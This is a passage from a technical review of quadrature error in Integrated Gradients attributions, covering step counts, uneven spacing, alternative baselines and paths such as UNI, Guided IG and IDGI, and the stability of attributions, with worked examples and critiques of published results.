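$$T_{2n}=\tfrac12\,(T_n+M_n).$$

The difference between the two rules is therefore exactly twice the difference between $T_n$ and $T_{2n}$. Both comparisons miss an oscillation that repeats at every step of the finer grid, as in the earlier cosine example. Gauss–Legendre points, which are unevenly spaced, provide a more independent comparison but require a full set of new gradients.

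| Test | Extra gradients | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness gap | none | errors of opposite sign |
| Values at $n$ and $2n$ | $n$ for right and trapezoidal sums | jumps or oscillations that affect both sums equally |
| Rankings at $n$ and $2n$ | $n$ for right and trapezoidal sums | errors that preserve the order |
| High-$n$ reference | several times $n$ | errors that the reference shares |
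| Left and right sums | 1 | changes in the gradient that reverse before the end |

### Step counts in recent studies

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) used Integrated Gradients to find the input words that mattered most for a language model's answer. They tried nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 on 100 examples from each of three reasoning datasets. The average completeness gap levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Qwen2.5 7B converged more slowly and less evenly, so they used 1,000 steps for it. They suggest that differences in architecture may explain this.

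An average that levels off does not show that each explanation is accurate. A gap can also stop falling because of rounding, which more steps do not remove. Wang and Atanasova needed the five most important words, and the gap was not the best test of those. They took absolute values before combining attributions so that positive and negative ones would not cancel, but the gap allows this cancellation. Checking whether 500 and 1,000 steps give the same five words would have tested the result they used.

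| Study | Model | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Atanasova | Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | 500 |
| Wang and Atanasova | Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 |
| *XU-RS* | classifier on SmolLM3-3B | 512 for 123 references, 2,048 for five |
| *GNN-VIEW* | graph-based weather model | 4 by default, 8 advised with a local GPU |
| *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* | digit classifier with three hidden layers | 64 |

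Hesse and colleagues used 128 steps for AlexNet in 2021. The counts in the table are not minimum requirements, and the studies used different tests and tolerances. *GNN-VIEW* chose 4 steps partly to keep an interactive tool fast. For the forecasts with the largest errors, the attributions at 4 steps summed to a median of 96% of the change in output, and some individual gaps exceeded 5%, so *GNN-VIEW* advises 8 steps when a GPU is available.

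The pathway study used its 64 steps to compute the contributions of individual routes. A single unit in the first hidden layer has 16,384 routes to one output, and for some images their positive and negative contributions almost cancel. The contributions of the routes through a unit always add up to that unit's contribution, even with one step, because the chain rule makes the two equal at every sample point. This equality therefore can't show whether enough steps were taken. Only a comparison of the total contribution with the actual change in output reflects the quadrature error, and it reveals little about the error in any single route.

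### Why a step count does not carry over

For a given tolerance, the earlier step estimate for a right sum depends on the model, the input, the baseline and the output being explained. Explaining a probability instead of a logit changes the gradients, and a more distant baseline changes both the gradients and the displacement. Other rules depend on different features of the gradient, so a step count that works for the midpoint rule may be far too low for a right sum.

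In the studies above, the number of steps needed varied even when most of these conditions stayed fixed. Four language models of similar size, tested on the same datasets, needed different numbers of steps. *XU-RS* used 512 points for some references and 2,048 for others, though the model and question stayed the same and only the baseline changed.

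## Can sample points be placed where the gradient changes most?

The steps in a Riemann sum can vary in length. Using short steps where the gradient changes quickly along the path and long steps elsewhere can reduce the error for the same number of gradient evaluations. The gain is large only if most of the change happens on a short part of the path. In published tests, uneven spacing reduced the number of steps by a factor of up to about four, but those tests measured accuracy only by the completeness gap.

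### Uneven steps leave the integral unchanged

Let the points be $0=\alpha_0<\alpha_1<\dots<\alpha_n=1$ and the step widths $h_k=\alpha_k-\alpha_{k-1}$. The right sum is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^n h_k\,g_i(\alpha_k).$$

The Riemann sum approaches the same integral for any choice of points, as long as the longest step shrinks to zero. The spacing affects only the quadrature error.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* applies this argument to a method for explaining models of health records, introduced in *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories* (Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson, 2026). The method keeps the straight path but moves along it on a different schedule, so any effect of the schedule must come from the finite number of steps. The method did better than ordinary Integrated Gradients in the genotype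 paper's tests, but it also uses a different baseline, so those tests don't show that the schedule caused the improvement.

Each gradient must be weighted by its width $h_k$ when the points are unevenly spaced. For example, if $F(z)=z^2$, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, setting $\alpha_k=(k/n)^2$ crowds the points towards the baseline. As $n$ grows, the weighted sum approaches the exact attribution of 1, but a plain average of the same gradients approaches $\frac23$ because it gives too much weight to the crowded part of the path. The path-sampled method of Kamalov and colleagues changes the weighting on purpose, so a different sampling density defines a different attribution.

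### The best spacing for a one-sided sum

With uneven steps, the error triangles of a one-sided sum have base $h_k$ and height roughly $|g'|h_k$. If they don't cancel, they add up to

$$E \approx \frac12\sum_k |g'(\alpha_k)|\,h_k^2 .$$

To minimise this sum, describe the spacing by a density $\rho(\alpha)$ that integrates to 1. Near $\alpha$ the step width is then $1/(n\rho)$. Replacing one of the two factors $h_k$ by this width turns the sum into an integral:

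$$E \approx \frac{1}{2n}\int_0^1 \frac{|g'|}{\rho}\,d\alpha .$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the smallest possible value:

$$\left(\int_0^1\sqrt{|g'|}\,d\alpha\right)^2 = \left(\int_0^1\sqrt{\frac{|g'|}{\rho}}\,\sqrt{\rho}\,d\alpha\right)^2 \le \int_0^1\frac{|g'|}{\rho}\,d\alpha\cdot\int_0^1\rho\,d\alpha .$$

The last integral is 1, and the two sides are equal when $\rho$ is proportional to $\sqrt{|g'|}$. So

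$$E_{\text{best}} \approx \frac{1}{2n}\left(\int_0^1\sqrt{|g'|}\,d\alpha\right)^2, \qquad E_{\text{even}} \approx \frac{1}{2n}\int_0^1|g'|\,d\alpha .$$

The best spacing gives all the triangles the same area. Where the gradient changes four times as fast, the points are half as far apart.

Both errors shrink as $1/n$, so better spacing improves only the constant. If the gradient changes at a constant rate, the two errors are equal. If all the change is spread evenly over a tenth of the path, the best spacing reduces the error tenfold. If that tenth contains only 90% of the change and the other 10% is spread evenly over the rest of the path, the best spacing reduces the error by a factor of only 2.8, and half the points have to go to the other nine tenths.

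When only the largest Hessian norm on the path is known, even spacing gives the smallest error bound. The bound then depends on the sum of the squared step lengths, as in a result in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, and for a fixed total length that sum is smallest when all steps are equal.

In an image model, one backward pass computes the gradients of all pixels, so all pixels share the same sample points. The best shared spacing uses $\sum_i|\Delta_i||g_i'|$ in place of $|g'|$. If the gradients of different pixels change at different points along the path, this sum is flatter than any single pixel's $|g_i'|$, and the gain from uneven spacing is smaller.

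The derivation minimises the triangles' total area without accounting for cancellation, so the spacing it gives can make the actual error larger. Suppose the gradient rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first tenth of the path and falls linearly back to 0 over the rest. With 20 equal steps, the right sum is exact because the overshoot and undershoot cancel. The derived spacing puts 5 steps in the first tenth and 15 in the rest. This lowers the total area from 0.05 to 0.04, but the right sum is now off by −0.02, or 4% of the exact integral.

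### Moving the points or changing the rule

The sharp softplus unit from the earlier comparison, with $\beta=50$, is a favourable case because nearly all of its gradient's rise falls on about a sixth of the path. Here $(\int\sqrt{|g'|})^2$ is about $\pi^2/\beta=0.20$, compared with 1 for even spacing, so the formula predicts a fivefold gain. For the smoother unit with $\beta=5$ it predicts only 6%. The actual errors of the sharp unit with ten steps are:

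| Rule | Even steps | Steps spaced by $\sqrt{\lvert g'\rvert}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right sum | +0.0454 | +0.0143 |
| Trapezoidal | −0.0046 | −0.0042 |
| Midpoint | +0.0047 | below 0.0001 |

The right sum improves by a factor of 3.2, less than predicted, because ten steps are too few for the triangle approximation to be accurate at the two ends. A midpoint rule with ten evenly spaced gradients is still three times as accurate, and it doesn't require knowing where the gradient changes.

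The trapezoidal rule hardly benefits because its error depends on $g''$, and its best point density is proportional to the cube root of $|g''|$. The midpoint rule's near-perfect result is partly luck, because the gradient's S-shaped curve and the new steps are symmetric about the same centre, which makes the errors on the two sides cancel.

### One set of points for every image

Measuring $|g'|$ for every input would require the gradient computations that better spacing is supposed to save. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi measure it once per model and reuse the result. Their method, RiemannOpt, computes the gradient at 128 evenly spaced points for each of 200 correctly classified images. It estimates $|g'|$ from the differences between gradients at neighbouring points and averages the estimates over all pixels and images. It then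 uses Powell's method, a numerical optimiser, to search for the points that minimise the sum of triangles.

Preparing the points takes 25,600 gradients. Swain and Singhi used the points on about 40,000 ImageNet images with 16 samples per image, which takes 640,000 gradients, so the preparation adds only 4%.

They tested InceptionV3 with three methods: ordinary Integrated Gradients, Blur IG, whose path runs from a blurred image to the sharp one, and Guided IG, which chooses its path according to the model's gradients. The table gives the completeness gap relative to the change in output:

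| Method | 16 samples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, even | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| Integrated Gradients, RiemannOpt | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Blur IG, even | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| Blur IG, RiemannOpt | 0.269 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG, even | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.725 | 0.612 |
| Guided IG, RiemannOpt | 0.666 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.610 |

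The claimed fourfold saving comes from Blur IG, where 16 optimised samples match 64 evenly spaced ones. For ordinary Integrated Gradients, 16 optimised samples don't quite match 32 evenly spaced ones, and the advantage disappears at 128 samples. In the table, only Blur IG with 128 optimised samples meets the usual 5% guideline.

The derivation predicts a constant ratio between the gaps for the two spacings, but for ordinary Integrated Gradients the ratio shrinks from 1.75 at 16 samples to 1.02 at 128. With optimised points, the gap falls by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 each time the number of samples doubles, close to the expected 2. The gap falls faster with evenly spaced points, possibly because errors along the path cancel better with equal steps, as in the example of the rising and falling gradient.

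### Why the gradient changes near the black baseline

On the straight path from a black image, the picture only gets brighter. Swain and Singhi found that $|g'|$ peaks at around $\alpha=0.1$, and they explain this as the brightness at which the model begins to recognise the image. InceptionV3's training included random brightness changes, which would help it recognise dark images. On Blur IG's path, most of the sharpening happens late, and $|g'|$ peaks at about 0.8.

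The explanation is plausible, but Swain and Singhi didn't test it by training models with different brightness changes. It implies that the points suit one combination of model and path, so a white or grey baseline would need new points. They also plotted $|g'|$ for several images to check whether the points suit each one, and the curves looked alike.

Guided IG breaks the method's main assumption because, in practice, its path depends on the number and position of the sample points. Moving the points therefore also moves the path on which $|g'|$ was measured. Swain and Singhi suggest that this explains the small gain. They also write that 16 optimised samples match 128 evenly spaced ones for Guided IG, but their figures are 0.666 and 0.612, respectively. Going from 16 to 32 optimised samples increased the gap.

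### What the scores measure

Swain and Singhi point out that the completeness gap is only a lower bound on the full error. A drop in the gap from 0.708 to 0.404 therefore shows that the sum of the attributions became more accurate, but the attributions of individual pixels may have improved more, less or not at all.

Their second measure, the insertion score, rose by up to 20%. The test restores the pixels of a blurred image in order of attribution and measures how quickly the model's confidence returns. Swain and Singhi acknowledge the score was not designed to measure numerical accuracy, but assume that exact attributions would generally score higher than inaccurate ones.

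Results for another method, Integrated Decision Gradients, count against using the score this way. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, multiply each gradient by the slope of the output along the path:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i = \Delta_i\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

This is a different integral. Its attributions add up to $\int(dF/d\alpha)^2\,d\alpha$, which generally differs from the change in output. For $F(z)=z/2$ between 0 and 1, they add up to 0.25, although the output rises by 0.5. Yet with evenly spaced samples on the image model ResNet101, the new method had an insertion score of 0.546, compared with 0.513 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. Moving away from the exact Integrated Gradients values can therefore raise the insertion score.

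### Using the output as a guide

The model's output can guide where to place the samples with little computation, since evaluating it takes only a forward pass. Walker and colleagues compute the output at $N$ evenly spaced points, then divide $M$ gradient samples among the segments between those points in proportion to how much the output rises on each. They recommend $N=M$ and use 50 of each. In one example, 31 of the 50 gradient samples fell between $\alpha=0$ and 0.2, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2. In another, Integrated Decision Gradients with 50 adaptive samples gave an attribution map equivalent to the one it gave with 600 evenly spaced samples.

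The paper describes the effect on ordinary Integrated Gradients as minor. On ResNet101, the insertion score rose from 0.513 to 0.532. The deletion score, which measures how slowly the model's confidence falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed, improved from 0.167 to 0.146. These changes are still about 60% as large as those from switching to Integrated Decision Gradients with even sampling.

It isn't clear that these results reflect a smaller quadrature error. Walker and colleagues attribute the slight drop in noise to taking fewer samples from the flat part of the path. But if each gradient is weighted by its step width, the flat part keeps its full share of the integral, however few samples it gets. If the test weighted all the gradients equally instead, it estimated a different integral.

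Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, also use the model's output to distribute the steps. They divide the path into a few equal intervals, compute the class probability at the boundaries and give each interval steps in proportion to $\sqrt{|\Delta F|}$, where $\Delta F$ is the change in probability across it. Steps within an interval are equal in size. They had first tried allocating steps in proportion to $|\Delta F|$, but this left almost none for intervals where the probability changed little.

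On InceptionV3, the probability for one image had reached 0.83 a quarter of the way along the path and was 0.89 at the end. The uneven scheme needed 2.7 times fewer steps than even spacing to reduce the completeness gap to 0.02, and 3.6 times fewer to reduce it to 0.005. The extra forward passes took 0.2 to 3.2% of the running time. Using more than eight intervals made the result worse because some intervals then received too few steps.

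The square root resembles the optimal density, but it is applied to the change in output, which indicates that the gradient is large, not that it is changing. Where the output rises steadily because every path gradient is constant, one step is enough, but this rule assigns many. In the earlier example $z_1^2-z_2^2$, the output never changes, so the rule gives no basis for placing points. The rule probably works on image classifiers because the probability rises over a short part of the path, and the gradient changes quickly at the start and end of that rise.

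Bhat and Raychowdhury's printed formula for even spacing adds up $m+1$ gradients but divides by $m$. For a linear model, this makes every attribution too large by a fraction $1/m$. If their code does the same, part of the gap they measured between their scheme and even spacing comes from the divisor rather than the spacing. They compared their scheme only with even spacing under this formula, and Swain and Singhi compared only one-sided sums, so neither test shows whether uneven spacing would beat an evenly spaced midpoint rule.

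### Adaptive quadrature in 2026

General-purpose integration software usually estimates the error on each interval as it runs and splits the intervals where the estimate is too large. *A Review of Error Estimation in Adaptive Quadrature* (2010) describes a common estimate, the difference between the results of a Gauss rule with $n$ points and its Kronrod extension, which keeps those points and adds $n+1$ more.

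Recent attribution work adapts the number of points rather than their position along the path. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) compares attributions computed with 16 and 32 Gauss–Legendre points, and continues to 64 or 128 if necessary. It accepts the result when the absolute changes across an array of attributions add up to at most 0.1% of the array's absolute total, plus a small constant, so changes of opposite sign can't cancel. Of four recorded cases, three used 32 points and one used 64.

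*XU-RS* also varied the number of sample points, using more for five of its references. It used 27.9% of the points it would have needed with the higher count for every reference, but that figure excludes the earlier runs and checks, so it doesn't measure time saved. *IGU-LoRA* (Cui et al., 2026) set the number of steps in advance from an error bound for the trapezoidal rule, though it integrated over a model's parameters instead of its inputs.

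Splitting intervals one after another uses graphics processors inefficiently, because they are fastest when they compute many gradients at once. Bhat and Raychowdhury raise this problem with Guided IG, where each step depends on the one before, so the processor can handle only one point at a time. They therefore choose all their sample points before computing the first gradient.

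## Can the path or the model be made smoother, and what does that change?

Spacing the steps unevenly doesn't change the integral being approximated, but changing the baseline, path or model does. The new integral may take fewer steps to approximate, but that doesn't show that it is a better answer to the original question.

For $F(z_1,z_2)=z_1z_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, both partial derivatives equal $\alpha$ at the point $(\alpha,\alpha)$ on the straight line, so each feature's exact attribution is 0.5. A right Riemann sum with two steps gives 0.75 for each. Another path raises $z_1$ to 1 first and then $z_2$. The gradient for $z_1$ is $z_2$, which is 0 on the first leg, and the gradient for $z_2$ is $z_1$, which is 1 on the second. One gradient per leg therefore gives this path's attributions, 0 and 1, with no quadrature error, but all the attribution goes to the feature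 that moves last.

Smoothing the model also changes the exact values, as the comparison of softplus with ReLU showed.

### A baseline found by unlearning

Choi and colleagues change the baseline. Their method, UNI, explains the probability of a class and computes a separate baseline for each image:

1. Change the model's weights $\theta$ by one gradient step that raises the loss on this image: $\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L/\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\|$, with $\eta=1$. The altered model has partly "unlearned" the image.
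2. Look for a nearby image $x+\delta$ to which the original model responds as the altered model responds to $x$. The search takes ten gradient steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. After each step it rescales $\delta$ to a length of 0.25.
3. Use $x'=x+\delta$ as the baseline and compute an ordinary right sum with 15 steps along the straight line.

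This takes 26 backward passes: one for the weights, ten for the search and 15 for the sum.

Choi and colleagues argue that unlearning smooths the model's decision boundary near the image. But the altered model only helps choose the baseline. All the gradients in the sum come from the original model, which is as curved as before.

UNI's baseline looks almost the same as the image. The average distance between them is 0.014 to 0.025 on one version of LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images. Yet confidence is 70 to 95% lower at the baseline, depending on the model. The baseline resembles an adversarial example more than a picture without features. The attributions therefore divide up the confidence that a barely visible change took away, whereas with a black baseline they divide up what the whole image adds to the output.

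Choi and colleagues tested whether the confidence rises steadily from baseline to image. Their score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the confidence never falls along the path. The table gives averages:

| Model | UNI | Integrated Gradients | Blur IG | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
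| VGG-16 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Swin-T | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

UNI has the highest score for every model, partly because its search is designed to find a low-confidence baseline close to the image.

### Does UNI's path have low curvature?

Choi and colleagues cite these scores as evidence that UNI's paths have much lower curvature, but the scores measure monotonicity, which does not determine curvature. The softplus unit with $\beta=50$ is monotone and has a perfect score, although its second derivative reaches 12.5. The nearly flat output $0.01\,\alpha(1-\alpha)$ has a score of 0 because it rises and falls symmetrically, but its second derivative is only −0.02.

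The UNI paper also cites appendix figures that plot the confidence along the paths. According to the introduction, the paper measures the model's normal curvature before and after unlearning, but no table, caption or passage gives a curvature value. In a small example with three Gaussian functions, UNI's path avoids the regions of high second derivative that a path from a random baseline crosses. The random baseline's path is also much longer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of curvature from that of length.

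For images, UNI's path is much shorter than the path from black. If UNI's 0.25 refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, which the paper doesn't specify, the shorter length alone divides the error bound by about 600,000 for the mid-grey image considered earlier, which lies 194 from black. Even if the Hessian norm $L$ were a thousand times larger on UNI's path, the bound would still be about 600 times smaller.

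There is reason to think that $L$ really is larger on the short path. Suppose the confidence is 0.95 at the image and 0.15 at the baseline, and the output is flat at the image because of saturation. A Taylor expansion around the image gives

$$F(x') = F(x) + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta,$$

with $H$ taken at some point of the path. There $|\Delta^\top H\Delta|$ equals $2\times0.8=1.6$, so the Hessian norm is at least $1.6/\|\Delta\|^2$. This minimum is 25.6 for a path of length 0.25 and 0.00004 for one of length 194. The minimums don't settle which path curves more, but confidence can't collapse over such a short distance from a flat start without strong curvature per unit of distance.

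UNI may still need fewer steps, because the error in the total attribution depends on $\Delta^\top H\Delta$, the curvature per fraction of the path. The confidence may rise gradually along UNI's path and abruptly along the path from black. Measuring $\Delta^\top H\Delta$ and $(H\Delta)_i$ on both paths could test this. Repeating the measurements with baselines at a distance of 0.25 in random directions would show how much of any difference comes from path length.

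For direct evidence on step counts, Choi and colleagues compare ResNet-18 attribution maps made with 1, 15 and 30 steps by eye. They conclude that UNI's maps stay consistent and that one step is enough, but they don't report the numerical differences.

With one step, a right Riemann sum uses only the gradient at the image. UNI and ordinary Integrated Gradients then multiply the same gradient by different displacements, so any difference between their one-step maps comes from the displacements, not from the curvature of the paths.

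A map can also look stable while its values are badly wrong. Suppose a model has two classes, and the difference between their logits changes linearly along the path while the confidence rises from 0.15 to 0.95. Every pixel's gradient then changes by the same factor. The one-step attributions add up to 0.22 instead of 0.80, but all are too small by the same factor, so the map looks the same as the exact one if the colours are scaled to the largest value.

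Gradients may not change this uniformly in a real network. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that gradients can differ greatly even between an image and its adversarial version.

### Guided IG avoids large gradients

In 2021, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, kept the baseline and changed the path. Let $\gamma_i(\alpha)$ be the value of feature $i$ along the path. Ideally, the path would minimise

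$$\sum_i\int_0^1\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\right|d\alpha .$$

This is the total attribution that accumulates before positive and negative parts cancel. It penalises large gradients whether or not they change, so it doesn't measure curvature.

Finding the best path would require the gradient everywhere in input space, so Guided IG uses a greedy rule. At each step, it selects the 10% of unfinished pixels (those that have not yet reached their final values) with the smallest absolute gradients, and moves only those towards the image. The rule delays pixels with large gradients because their gradients may shrink before they move.

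The order in which features move can determine their attributions. For $z_1z_2$ with baseline $(0.01,0)$, $z_1$ has the smaller gradient, so the rule raises it all the way first, giving $z_1$ an attribution of 0 and $z_2$ an attribution of 1. Changing the baseline to $(0,0.01)$ reverses both the order and the attributions. Ordinary Integrated Gradients gives each feature close to 0.5 with either baseline.

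Kapishnikov and colleagues show that the Guided IG path can also be up to $\sqrt N$ times as long as the straight line for $N$ features, or 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The extra length makes the sum harder to compute accurately. This is consistent with Swain and Singhi's measurements, which found much larger completeness gaps for Guided IG than for the straight path.

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested accuracy with closed paths that run from an image through two random points and back. They argue that the true attribution of such a path is zero for every pixel, because averaging over all closed paths cancels each path against its reverse. Over 10,000 paths, Guided IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times lower than Integrated Gradients' on three image models.

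However, exact attributions don't have to be zero on a closed path. For $z_1z_2$, going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, then to $(1,1)$ and straight back to $(0,0)$ gives exact totals of −0.5 for $z_1$ and 0.5 for $z_2$. The test therefore measures the combined effect of route dependence and any quadrature error.

They also measured how well the attributions separated annotated objects from their surroundings, using 200 steps and a black baseline. A score of 0.5 is chance level. On ImageNet photographs, the score for an Inception model rose from 0.655 with Integrated Gradients to 0.712 with Guided IG. On retina scans, it fell from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised the retina score to 0.863. These scores measure where the attributions lie, not how accurately the sum approximates its integral.

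### Geodesic paths

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, look for the shortest path under a measure of length that depends on the model. They define the length of a path $\gamma(t)$ with the matrix $\nabla F\,\nabla F^\top$, which gives

$$\text{length} = \int_0^1\left|\nabla F\cdot\frac{d\gamma}{dt}\right|dt = \int_0^1\left|\frac{dF}{dt}\right|dt .$$

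This length is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along the path. Every path along which the output never falls has the same length, $F(x)-F(x')$, and no path is shorter. If the straight line is such a path, it is already a shortest path. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that shortest paths aren't unique where the gradient is zero, but they aren't always unique elsewhere either.

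Their main theorem states that the absolute attributions add up to the absolute change in output if and only if the path is a geodesic (a shortest path). The linear function $F=2z_1-z_2$ is a counterexample. Every path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives attributions of 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by 1.

The proof assumes that the path always runs parallel to the gradient, and from $(0,0)$ such a path can only reach multiples of $(2,-1)$. The theorem can therefore only apply to baselines and inputs connected by such a path.

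In practice the method minimises a different quantity. For models with few inputs, it links sampled points to their nearest neighbours and weights each link by its length times the size of the gradient along it. A standard algorithm then finds the path with the lowest total weight.

For images, Salek and Enguehard's method starts from the straight line and adjusts the points to avoid large gradients while staying close to that line. The printed formula subtracts the gradient's norm from the quantity to be minimised, which would draw the path towards large gradients, so the sign is probably a misprint. Salek and Enguehard call this norm a "curvature" term, but a linear model with large coefficients has a large gradient and no curvature.

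They tested the image version on 100 photographs with a ConvNeXt classifier. They masked the highest-ranked pixels and measured how much the class probability fell, summarised over several masking levels. The score was 0.27 for the geodesic method and 0.21 for Integrated Gradients, with no confidence intervals reported. The geodesic method took about 840 seconds per image, and Integrated Gradients took about one second.

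The experiment did not vary the number of steps or measure the quadrature error, so it doesn't show whether these paths are easier to integrate along.

### Where the noise in attribution maps comes from

Attribution maps for images often have isolated bright pixels far from the object, and researchers disagree about the cause. Choi and colleagues attribute the pixels to poorly chosen baselines and high curvature. Kapishnikov and colleagues list three explanations from earlier work (curvature, the finite sum and the choice of baseline) and add evidence for large gradients along the straight path.

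They observed that the gradient's norm is about ten times larger than the slope of the output along the path. In one example, the slope was close to zero from $\alpha=0.3$ onwards, but the gradient stayed large and pointed mostly across the path. Gradients at different points on the path also pointed in similar directions, so their contributions to irrelevant pixels accumulated.

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, turned this observation into a correction that works on any path. They split each step of the path into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. To first order, the perpendicular part doesn't change the output, so they call it the noise direction and leave it out. With gradient $g$ at point $x_k$, the contribution of one step to feature $i$ becomes

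$$\frac{g_i^2}{\|g\|^2}\,\big(F(x_{k+1})-F(x_k)\big).$$

These contributions add up to the exact change in output at every step, so the completeness gap is zero even with a single step. IDGI users therefore can't use the gap to choose a step count.

For the linear function $F=2z_1-z_2$, Integrated Gradients gives the exact attributions, 2 and −1, from one gradient, while IDGI gives 0.8 and 0.2. IDGI's correction removes the difference, 1.2 and −1.2, which Yang and colleagues call noise, although the model has no curvature and the Riemann sum has no error.

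IDGI credits $z_2$ with raising the output, even though raising $z_2$ lowers it. If the path changes only $z_1$, IDGI gives 1.6 to $z_1$ and 0.4 to $z_2$, which didn't change. This lets black pixels receive attribution from a black baseline, but a feature's attribution no longer describes what changing that feature did.

Yang and colleagues say they don't aim to reduce numerical error. They also acknowledge that IDGI violates linearity, which requires the attributions for a weighted sum of models to equal the same weighted sum of the individual models' attributions.

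In their tests with 200 steps, IDGI improved the insertion score for all 11 image models and all three paths. On InceptionV3 with the straight path, the score rose from 0.348 to 0.478. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the comparison on ten models and mostly confirmed the gains. The exceptions included Blur IG on MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2, where IDGI lowered the insertion score.

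Singhi and Kumari also varied the number of steps, which tests the finite-sum explanation indirectly. On InceptionV3 the insertion scores were:

| Steps | Integrated Gradients | With IDGI |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.129 | 0.382 |
| 64 | 0.133 | 0.409 |
| 128 | 0.135 | 0.419 |

From 8 to 128 steps, the insertion score rose by 0.024 for Integrated Gradients and by 0.224 with IDGI. In Swain and Singhi's tests on the same type of model, going from 32 to 128 steps removed more than four fifths of Integrated Gradients' completeness gap. A large improvement in the total thus barely changed the insertion score, which suggests that the finite sum is not the main reason Integrated Gradients scores low. However, the insertion score depends only on the ranking of pixels and doesn't measure visible noise directly.

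Singhi and Kumari attribute IDGI's greater sensitivity to its first-order approximation at each step, which is more accurate when the steps are short.

The explanations differ in what happens as the number of steps grows without limit:

| Proposed cause | With infinitely many steps |
|---|---|
| Finite sum | disappears |
| Curvature | its effect on quadrature error disappears, but its effect on the exact integral remains |
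| Choice of baseline | remains |
| Large gradients across the path | remains |

The perpendicular parts that IDGI identifies belong in the last row. Each one shrinks as the steps get shorter, but their number grows at the same rate, so their sum doesn't vanish. A user can separate the first cause from the others by adding steps until the individual attributions stop changing. Any speckle that remains is part of the exact integral, and removing it requires a different integral.

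### Models that need only a few gradients

Another option is to design the model so that its exact integral is easy to compute. The bias-free networks that Hesse and colleagues tested need only one gradient when the baseline is zero, but their exact maps can still be noisy. The exact map is the gradient at the image multiplied by the image, so any speckle in that gradient also appears in the map, and none of this noise comes from approximating the integral with a finite sum.

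The polynomial graph networks of Feng and colleagues allow any baseline, but the number of gradients needed to guarantee an exact result doubles with each block, so ten blocks would need 512. Fewer gradients may be accurate enough for a deep network of this kind, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

Both designs make the integral easy because the form of the gradient along the path is known in advance, not because curvature is low. The bias-free network can bend sharply in directions away from the line to the baseline, and a polynomial can have very large second derivatives. For an existing network with biases and ordinary activations, the form of the gradient isn't known in advance. Explaining a replacement model with a simpler integral doesn't show how the original network reached its output.

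## Does low curvature keep explanations consistent under small perturbations?

Low curvature limits part of the change in exact attributions when the input moves slightly, provided the curvature is low around the path as well as on it. The change also depends on the size of the gradient. In training experiments, smoother networks usually gave steadier explanations under random noise. UNI, the unlearning method from the previous section, also scored better than ordinary Integrated Gradients in attack tests, but those tests don't show that low curvature was the reason.

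An explanation is consistent if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. Choi and colleagues argue that low curvature on and near the path improves consistency and reduces quadrature error. These two claims need separate arguments because the exact integral can itself be unstable, in which case using more steps won't make the explanation consistent.

### How exact attributions respond to the input

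Keep the baseline fixed and move the input. The attribution of feature $i$ is its displacement $\Delta_i$ times its average path gradient, and both factors can change. Differentiating with respect to feature $j$ of the input gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{IG}_i}{\partial x_j} = \underbrace{\int_0^1 g_i\,d\alpha}_{\text{only if } i=j} + \;\Delta_i\int_0^1 \alpha\,H_{ij}\,d\alpha .$$

The first term comes from the displacement, which changes only if feature $i$ changes. The second comes from the gradients, which change because moving the input moves every point on the path except the baseline. The point at $\alpha$ moves $\alpha$ times as far as the input, so curvature near the input affects the second term more than curvature near the baseline does.

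*Explaining Explanations* also uses the fact that an attribution is a differentiable function of the input. It defines Integrated Hessians by applying Integrated Gradients to the attribution of feature $i$, which gives a Hessian term for every pair of features plus a first-order term when $i=j$.

Adding the derivatives over all $i$ gives $\int g_j\,d\alpha + \int\alpha\,(H\Delta)_j\,d\alpha$, which integration by parts reduces to $g_j(1)$, the gradient of the output at the input, as completeness requires. The sum of the attributions therefore changes by exactly as much as the output. If the output stays the same, instability can only shift credit between features, and the completeness gap cannot reveal it.

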